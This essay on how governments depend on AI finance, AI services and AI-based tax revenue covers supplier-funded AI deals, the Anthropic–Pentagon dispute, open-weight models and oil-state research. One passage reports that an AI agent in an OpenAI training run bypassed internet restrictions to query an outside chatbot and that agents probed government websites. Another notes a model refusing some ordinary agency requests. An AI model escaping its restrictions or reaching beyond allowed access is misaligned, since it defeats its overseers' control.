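The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026 examined 14 deals since 2023 in which companies invested in AI businesses that promised to buy their products. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) puts the totals at about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. These amounts measure different things and cannot be meaningfully added together. The AI businesses accounted for about $320 billion of the debt, some of which their investors had guaranteed.

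In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Such deals can make sense if the developer later earns enough from its customers to pay for what it ordered. If it doesn't, the supplier loses both its investment and its expected sales.

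When Anthropic went public in November 2026, about a quarter of the money it raised came from suppliers and so fits the IMF's description. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of $79 billion. It raised a further $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven make or rent out computing hardware. The public offering took place during a sell-off in technology shares. Anthropic also had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

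### CoreWeave and the price of default insurance

CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, is in a much weaker position. It owed $46.8 billion at the end of September 2026, and its net interest cost for that quarter was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

Investors can insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. In mid-October the annual premium for CoreWeave passed 1,100 basis points, or $11 for every $100 insured, for the first time in data from S&P Global Market Intelligence. KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* reports that this implied a 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. *KI-Schulden* (2026) puts the premium on 25 November at 1,314 basis points and the implied chance of default at 68 percent.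 Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) reports a quote as high as 1,534 that day from another data company, ICE.

Analysts calculate these probabilities from the premium. A common approximation is

chance of default within *T* years = 1 − exp[−*sT* / (1 − *R*)]

where *s* is the annual premium and *R* is the share of their money that lenders get back after a default. With a premium of 13.14 percent, five years and the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 percent, the answer is 67 percent. If they recovered only 20 percent, the same premium would imply 56 percent, because each default would cost the insurer more. Insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the formula tends to overstate the danger. And because these contracts sometimes change hands fewer than ten times a day, a few trades can move the price. People betting on the website Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy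 by 2029 at only 28 percent, although that covers a shorter period.

The premium also reveals something about rescues. If investors expected the government to repay CoreWeave's lenders, insurance against a default would be much cheaper.

CoreWeave's failure would probably do less damage than the collapse of a large bank. Its creditors would take over working data centres and would have good reason to keep renting them out. Nvidia would bear some of the loss, because it has promised to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* Nvidia's accounts list its maximum exposure to guarantees of all kinds as $118 billion, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. The danger would be greater if several such companies failed together, because their creditors would all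 be trying to rent out or sell the same kind of chips.

That could happen if demand is lower than expected. The research firm Gartner estimates that data centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their costs, but forecasts that AI will bring in only $3.6 trillion.

### The backstop that OpenAI disowned

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November 2025 that the company hoped to raise money from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and she spoke of a federal "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its annual revenue was roughly $20 billion.

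If lenders would charge OpenAI 9 percent interest without a government guarantee and 5 percent with one, the guarantee would save OpenAI $4 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. The government would pay nothing at first, but taxpayers would bear the risk of default, which lenders would otherwise charge the extra 4 percentage points to take.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout. But in late October OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. Like a guarantee, a tax credit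 lowers the cost of building, but the government pays it even if the project succeeds.

OpenAI did not threaten to stop building, so the episode is a failed request for help rather than a use of leverage. Sacks refused on the grounds that the country did not depend on any one company. It had at least five major AI developers, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument against rescuing a single company that has made mistakes, but it would be much weaker if investors lost faith in all of them.

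### Rescues and government stakes in 2026

Campaigners spent much of 2026 trying to rule out a rescue in advance. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urged Democrats to refuse one, and the writers' organization, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the call in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Horowitz, a conservative, opposes a rescue just as firmly. Such promises are easier to make before a crisis than to keep during one. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

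Some critics believe a bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation or tax relief. They count three measures as covert bailouts: a permitting bill the Senate passed in November 2026, a decision that summer by the Securities and Exchange Commission to relax rules for some data centre debt, and a White House request to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks.

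This definition is too broad to show that officials were responding to financial distress. The permitting bill would help a healthy AI company as much as a failing one, and the decision on data centre debt came before the autumn sell-off. The liability request, on 12 November, came after the worst of the sell-off, but it also came after Republicans had lost control of Congress in an election, which left them only weeks to act.

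Nvidia offers a clearer example of a government trying to protect a company's value. According to Horowitz, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting an affair with an executive at a Singapore company whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. By 20 November Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value. Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang. It did, and on 23 November the company regained nearly $1 trillion. The former labour secretary Robert Reich, quoted in Common Dreams, said the government had in effect declared Huang and Nvidia too big to fail.

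No public money changed hands, and Trump had other possible motives. Common Dreams describes Huang as Trump's close friend and reports that Trump's Nvidia holdings gained up to $15 million that day. A president worried only about savers' retirement accounts might have done the same, so the outcome does not show which motive mattered.

Trump then floated the idea of a government stake in Nvidia. The government had already acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that such holdings concentrate power in Washington. They would also deepen the government's dependence, because if it owned a tenth of Nvidia, it would lose money whenever regulators restricted what Nvidia could sell.

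### The pause in Texas

Texas had more data centres than any state except Virginia, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed them. On 3 August 2026 he halted new connections to the state's electricity grid and ordered an audit of the projects' power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits until the audit was finished, but it reportedly kept issuing some.

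His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to stop all approvals until the legislature passed new protections. Among other conditions, she wanted companies to hire union labour and give up non-disclosure agreements, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). She won on 3 November, and Democrats also took control of both houses of Congress.

Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.56 percent, its largest drop in 19 months. *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) reported that analysts blamed the election. The delay is odd, because investors already knew the main results on 4 November, when the largest technology companies' shares rose. Worries about AI companies' debts had been growing for weeks and probably made the fall worse. But the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data centre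 capacity due to open in 2028, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026).

This was a discipline episode, but Hinojosa did not give way. When CNN asked her about the market's reaction that day, she repeated that building should stop until Texas had new laws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). Trump did not mention the sell-off in his one public appearance that day. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the next morning that there was still plenty of room for data centres to grow.

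Hacker and Pierson's work on the early welfare state suggests that states would be more wary than the federal government of losing investment, since a company can leave a state more easily than it can leave the country. But Texas could risk losing projects because it had far more than it could use. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the grid, which Abbott put at about five times peak demand. A pause on new permits might not affect the roughly 25 gigawatts of data centres already under construction. Developers also had fewer places to go, since states likely to restrict data centres held about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate.

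The costs and benefits also fall on different people. Texans worry about their electricity bills and water, while a fall in Nvidia's shares hurts savers everywhere. In an October poll, 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limiting the number of data centres. A governor who defies investors on this issue is therefore doing what most of her voters want.

Hinojosa's resolve is still untested, since she does not take office until 19 January 2027 and the legislature's session runs until May. Abbott's pause is better evidence that a state can restrain AI investment, because he put it into effect.

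### Dependence, lobbying or rivalry with China

The federal government has been more reluctant to regulate AI. Trump said in November 2026 that his administration would not "allow" any "robust regulation" of AI. Fear of losing investment could explain this, but so could the industry's political influence or a wish to stay ahead of China, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| What researchers could observe | Dependence on investment | Lobbying | Rivalry with China |
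|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment falls sharply | More concessions | Little change | Little change |
| The industry's closest allies lose office | Little change | Fewer concessions | Little change |
| Rules on selling advanced chips to China | Loose | Loose | Strict |
| China accepts limits on its own AI | Little change | Little change | More willingness to regulate |
| Rules that companies dislike but that would not slow building | Officials adopt them | Officials resist them | Officials adopt them |

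Chip exports are evidence that rivalry with China is not the whole explanation. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than it could previously sell there, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Fear of China also doesn't easily explain his intervention for Huang, given the suspicions that led to the resignation. But some officials defended chip sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, which would fit the rivalry explanation.

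The sell-off of 5 November is an imperfect test of whether the government depends on AI investment, because the election that set it off also changed what politicians wanted and how long Republicans had to pass their bills. Two other possible influences on policy, AI companies' lobbyists and China's capabilities, were the same the next morning. A slump with a purely financial cause, such as a CoreWeave default, would be a better test. If the White House then dropped a planned restriction on AI and there had been no new lobbying campaign, fear of lost investment would be the most likely reason.

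The new Congress will help test the lobbying explanation. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through his company SpaceX, gave nearly $450 million to Republicans before the election, according to *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk*. Democrats will face the same economy without owing him anything. If they also abandon their plans for independent testing of AI systems, Musk's donations can't be the reason. Researchers would still need to check whether other AI companies had started giving to Democrats.

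The US government has not always deferred to the AI industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI laws that large technology companies had lobbied for. In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry does little harm to the industry unless it leads to penalties or new rules, so the government's dependence on AI investment gives officials only a weak reason to avoid opening one.

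None of this shows that dependence on AI investment has changed federal policy, since Trump seems to agree with the industry about regulation anyway. Internal forecasts of lost investment would be better evidence than officials' public explanations, because officials can defend a decision more easily by talking about China than by admitting they are worried about share prices.

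## Government dependence on AI services

An AI service that a government uses in its own work can stop within a day, while AI investment falls over months. The loss directly affects whoever was using the service. If a benefits office uses a model to sort its letters and the model becomes unavailable, staff have to read the letters themselves. A tax cut for the supplier would not clear the backlog, which requires another model or people who still know how to do the work.

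How quickly a supplier can cut off service depends on where the model runs. Many customers send each request to computers the supplier controls, so the supplier can refuse the next one. If a government has a copy on a network the supplier cannot reach, the copy keeps working after the two fall out, but it no longer improves. This difference mattered in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

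### Two restrictions on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users came to allow offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

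Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

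On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

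Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

### How long the Pentagon took to switch

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers would accept his terms. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts, but in February none could readily take over Claude's classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". A new supplier also needs clearance, and Anthropic's had taken 18 months of vetting. Claude was also embedded in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates.

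The six months ended in late August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the military was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, a week before the Pentagon announced it had stopped. This is consistent with Michael's account only if the later use was outside Maven. The Pentagon made the announcement after an appeals court ruling on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

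The Pentagon depended on Claude heavily but temporarily. Replacing it took more than half a year, and for up to six months of that time the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which the Pentagon had declared a security risk.

It is less clear how much the military lost by switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he was defending his own department's decision. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. But the complaint was mainly about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where Claude would also have been less useful because users could not build agents or connect a model to their email.

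### What each side could withhold

Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon's existing systems. It could refuse a new contract or withhold future models, but the court found that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its restrictions on Claude's use were purely contractual, and it could not enforce them by technical means or see directly how the military used the model. Amodei did not threaten a sudden exit, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

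He could afford to refuse because the agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. Like HSBC in 2008, the company had an outside option, in its case income from other customers.

The ban on contractors threatened that income. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's leverage thus came largely from other companies' need for military work, which gave them a reason to drop Anthropic.

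Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if its rivals had insisted on the same restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity, but their employers took Pentagon contracts.

Dependence on Claude did not make the Pentagon accept the restrictions, which were the main issue. It probably affected the timing, since the Pentagon would not have needed six months' notice if it could have replaced Claude in a week. It also changed how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said his first aim was now to have several models, which is one of Emerson's remedies for dependence.

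### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could access deployed systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

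The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation during a war, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

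The two courts differed less in their views of the technology than in their verdicts. Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next version. A government that wants up-to-date models therefore depends on the developer's decisions about how they behave. The same is true of Google's and OpenAI's models.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable worry about restrictions a company might add later, but a weaker objection to the two restrictions in dispute, which had been in the terms from the start.

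On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

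Outside the Pentagon, the government is using Claude more. On 27 October Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, announced a 40 percent discount for federal, state and local bodies. BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that about 500 government organizations use Claude and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown roughly 20-fold in a year. These are Anthropic's own figures, which nobody has independently verified. The agencies have no minimum spending commitment, so they can leave without penalty, but at the Pentagon the slow part of leaving was removing Claude from the systems built around it.

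### When a service stops

Interruptions that nobody intends as a negotiating tactic can also show how much a public body relies on a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. The incident shows that an agency can lose part of a service without an outage when the model's general safety rules do not suit its work.

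Two larger interruptions in 2026 are weaker evidence of how much governments depend on AI services. In one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 18 days after its launch. Few agencies could have reorganized their work around such a new model, and any agency that still had access to an older one could have switched back. An equally long suspension a year later might do much more damage.

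In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use lets a model act through other software, for example by running code or searching the web. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. News coverage described it mainly as a pause in training. If the pause on tool use had extended to customers, an office that used the model to update records could no longer have done so, though one that used it to answer questions would have noticed little.

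No public body appears to have reported losing a service in either interruption. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that governments could manage without these models, because agencies have little reason to publicize such a loss.

### Concentration among suppliers

Financial regulators have started to list the technology companies whose failure would disrupt banks and insurers. In November 2025 the European Union's financial supervisors named 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but many customers use their models through cloud companies that are on it.

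In Britain the Treasury can designate critical third parties, which the financial regulators then supervise. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had yet to designate any.

Both regimes are about finance, so they are only indirect evidence on governments, although government departments buy from many of the same cloud companies. They also concern dependence rather than leverage, since the test is how much damage a company's failure would do.

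Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. The authority concluded that technical barriers and the fees for moving data out discouraged switching. Some customers may also have stayed because they were satisfied.

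### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

Having several AI suppliers protects a government only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of two models is unavailable on 1 percent of days. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If half of each model's failures come from a cloud provider they share, both will be down on about one day in 200. A department that buys two models through the same cloud has much less protection than it might expect from having two suppliers.

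Open-weight models might end a government's dependence on a supplier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a government can run a copy on its own computers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this gives a government control that no supplier's policy can take away, and claims that open models already match commercial ones for most tasks.

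The argument about control is sound for a model the government has already downloaded. The Pentagon had part of this protection with Claude because Anthropic could not access the deployed copies, but the Pentagon was still bound by Anthropic's terms and needed the company for new versions. Open-weight licences usually restrict use much less. A government with the staff and chips can also retrain an open model itself, but it would still depend on hardware suppliers.

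The claim of equal performance is weaker. On the research firm Artificial Analysis's index in late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its model, which it placed ahead of other open-weight models. An index of general ability does not show how well a model sorts letters, and the weaker model may be good enough for many office tasks. But a government may want the best model available for finding software flaws before an enemy does.

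A further difficulty for defence ministries is that, as Grogan points out, the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions. A government can inspect how such a model behaves but may not be able to rule out hidden flaws. American officials who called Anthropic a supply chain risk would be unlikely to prefer a model from China. Meta and OpenAI, among others, have also published open models, but these developers can stop publishing new ones.

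An open model is therefore more useful to most agencies as a reserve than as a complete replacement. An agency would need to install the model and test it on the agency's own work before the main service failed. The Pentagon had willing suppliers within days of its break with Anthropic but still needed more than half a year to finish switching.

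## When tax revenue comes from AI and not from workers

Governments depend on their citizens as well as on companies. Citizens do the work, pay most of the taxes and serve in the army, and they can sometimes refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states look after their people in large part because of this dependence, and that AI could end it. The argument resembles Lindblom's, with citizens in place of investors.

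### What states have needed from citizens

In the historical half of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them. A country that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

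The second half is a forecast of what happens if AI systems come to do much of the work. They would also generate much of the income a state can tax, so the state would gain less from educating its people and more from the profits of AI. Automated surveillance and weapons could reduce its need for police and soldiers and make protests easier to suppress. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters or restricting their rights.

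The historical half of the argument is weaker than it looks. Russia drafted serfs into its army for a century and a half before it abolished serfdom in 1861. The state depended on them, but they had little leverage because they could rarely refuse together. Taxes don't always lead to representation either. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, but no pressure for democracy.

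The forecast also has to account for pensioners, whom governments court even though they do little paid work and no military service. Their votes seem to be reason enough. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' right to vote is safe only because the state still needs everybody else. That reply is untested, because no democracy has yet stopped needing its workers. Kulveit and colleagues' own figures show that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

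### Oil income and democracy

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income other than taxes on its people's work. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several of their neighbours. A government with that much oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It can also buy support and pay for a larger security force. Ross adds that oil-based growth may not produce the educated, specialized workforce that gained bargaining power against elites elsewhere.

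Ross tested the link with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's fuel exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and the state's previous score, among other things. Each additional percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. Kuwait, where these exports were 46 percent of GDP, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country without them.

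This result relies on comparing different countries, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. When Ross controlled for fixed differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote. Most of his other variables also lost significance, so 27 years of data may have been too little for such a demanding test.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, an early 2007 draft of an article published in 2011, Haber and Menaldo followed countries from before they became major oil or mineral producers and compared producers with similar countries that had no oil. For example, they compared Venezuela with Colombia. The two had belonged to the same state until 1830 and were equally poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. Haber and Menaldo concluded that dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on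 democracy in either direction. The published article examined 53 resource-reliant countries. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from that article. They objected that it compared oil states largely with their own past. Oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without much oil did so faster. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. With the dividing line at $500, countries below it became democratic at five times the rate of those above it. There was no such gap before 1980.

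Their explanation is that governments seized control of the oil industry in the 1970s, though they admit they cannot prove this was the cause. One estimate they cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. The size of the effect is also uncertain. They estimate that a large increase in oil income, of about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

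Together, the studies support a link between oil and lasting dictatorship since about 1980. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites a statistical summary of 29 studies and 246 estimates, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia provides some direct evidence on taxation. Villagers monitored officials more closely when public money was presented as taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall.

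Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries fear voters will take their property, and that oil revenue eases this fear by giving the state something else to spend. AI revenue might have the opposite effect, because the property voters would want to tax would be the AI companies themselves.

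AI revenue would also differ from oil revenue in who owns its source. After the 1970s, oil-rich governments mostly owned the source of their income. A government that taxed private AI companies would not own them, and the companies might be able to move their investment elsewhere. The government might need its citizens less than Kuwait's rulers do but still have to defer to investors in the way Lindblom described. On the other hand, oil revenue can only pay for soldiers and police, while AI might replace some of them.

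### Norway and the order of events

Norway was the sixteenth most oil-reliant country in Ross's 2001 ranking, with fuel exports of 13 percent of GDP, and it has remained a democracy. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, more than half a century before it found its large oil fields. Kuwait's rulers, by contrast, had oil money before the country became independent. This suggests that oil may entrench whatever institutions are already in place, in which case an established democracy would have little to fear from AI revenue.

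Other research only partly supports this. Some studies in Ross's 2015 review find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but contributes to the collapse of poorer ones. The effect of strong institutions is hard to separate from that of wealth, because most countries that had either when they found oil had both.

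A democracy can also survive but work less well. Ross lists seven studies of regions or towns within countries, including the United States, Brazil and India, that all found windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office. In Brazil, extra money from the federal government also increased corruption and led to less educated candidates for mayor. So existing institutions may limit the damage, but the money can also weaken them.

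Norway is a limited test of the forecast about AI because Norwegians still work and pay high taxes on their wages, and the army still conscripts them. Oil gave the state additional income without removing its need for those taxes. The state also puts its oil revenue into an investment fund and limits how much the government can spend from it each year, which keeps the budget dependent on ordinary taxes. A country where AI had replaced most workers could save its AI revenue in the same way only if it had another source of income.

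### How far wages support the state

In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. The share that comes from labour is somewhat lower, because income tax also falls on dividends, interest and pensions. But workers also pay sales taxes out of their wages, so the state depends on employment for more than the taxes on pay.

To see what would happen if AI companies' profits replaced part of the wage bill, suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. Wages are taxed at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, and consumption taxes raise 12 percent of output. These rates are assumptions, chosen so that taxes on wages supply half of the revenue.

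| Wages that become AI profit | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Consumption taxes | Total revenue | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 50% |
| One third | 12 | 9 | 12 | 33 | 36% |
| Two thirds | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 20% |
| All | 0 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 0% |

Total revenue falls by only 3 when a third of wages disappears, because the state still taxes that income, though at the lower rate on profits. It could recover the whole loss by raising the tax on profits from 15 to 20 percent, but wages would then supply only 33 percent of revenue, slightly less than before the increase. A higher tax on profits can therefore replace the lost money, but it does not keep the state dependent on its workers.

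The share of tax revenue that comes from wages can fall even if no worker loses anything. Suppose AI doubles output to 200 while wages stay at 60. At the same tax rates, revenue rises to 63, and wages supply 29 percent of it. If people stopped working, the government would lose as much money as before, but it could bear the loss more easily because it would be much richer.

The table's revenue figures are optimistic in two ways. They hold consumption taxes steady, although people without wages would spend less unless the state supported them. If it did, part of the consumption tax they paid would be the state's own money coming back. The figures are also based on profits staying in the country. If the third of wages became the profit of a foreign company that paid no tax in the country, revenue would fall by 6 instead of 3.

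### The token tax

Partly because of the last problem, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI where people use it. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers and programmers by the token. The token tax would add a percentage to that bill, and the seller would owe the added amount to the government. Greece would collect the tax on a Greek customer's purchases even if the developer were American and the data centre were in Ireland.

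Developers would have a reason to underreport tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers. If a check failed, officials would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from how Norway taxes oil companies. As a last resort, auditors could examine how the model had produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods do not yet work reliably. A company that ran an open model on its own computers would also be hard to tax, because it would receive no bill.

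A more basic difficulty is that they would tax only final consumers and exempt AI services that one business sells to another. This avoids discouraging investment, but a law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with their concern that companies might run their own models to avoid the tax. In the example above, a 10 percent token tax would make up the loss of 3 only if taxable sales came to 30, more than the 20 in wages that AI replaced. Sales to consumers would be unlikely to reach that level.

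Irwin and colleagues think governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But to answer the objection that the tax would slow the spread of AI, they suggest applying it only after AI has transformed economic growth. Parliament could do both by passing the law early and including a condition for when the tax begins. But investors may respond to the expected tax before it raises any money, and a later government could repeal the law before it took effect.

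They support their claim about timing by citing oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries, which have high average incomes and spend heavily on their citizens. The Gulf states are better evidence that a state can be generous to people who have little power over it. Citizens may live well, but they have few means of objecting if the ruler changes his mind.

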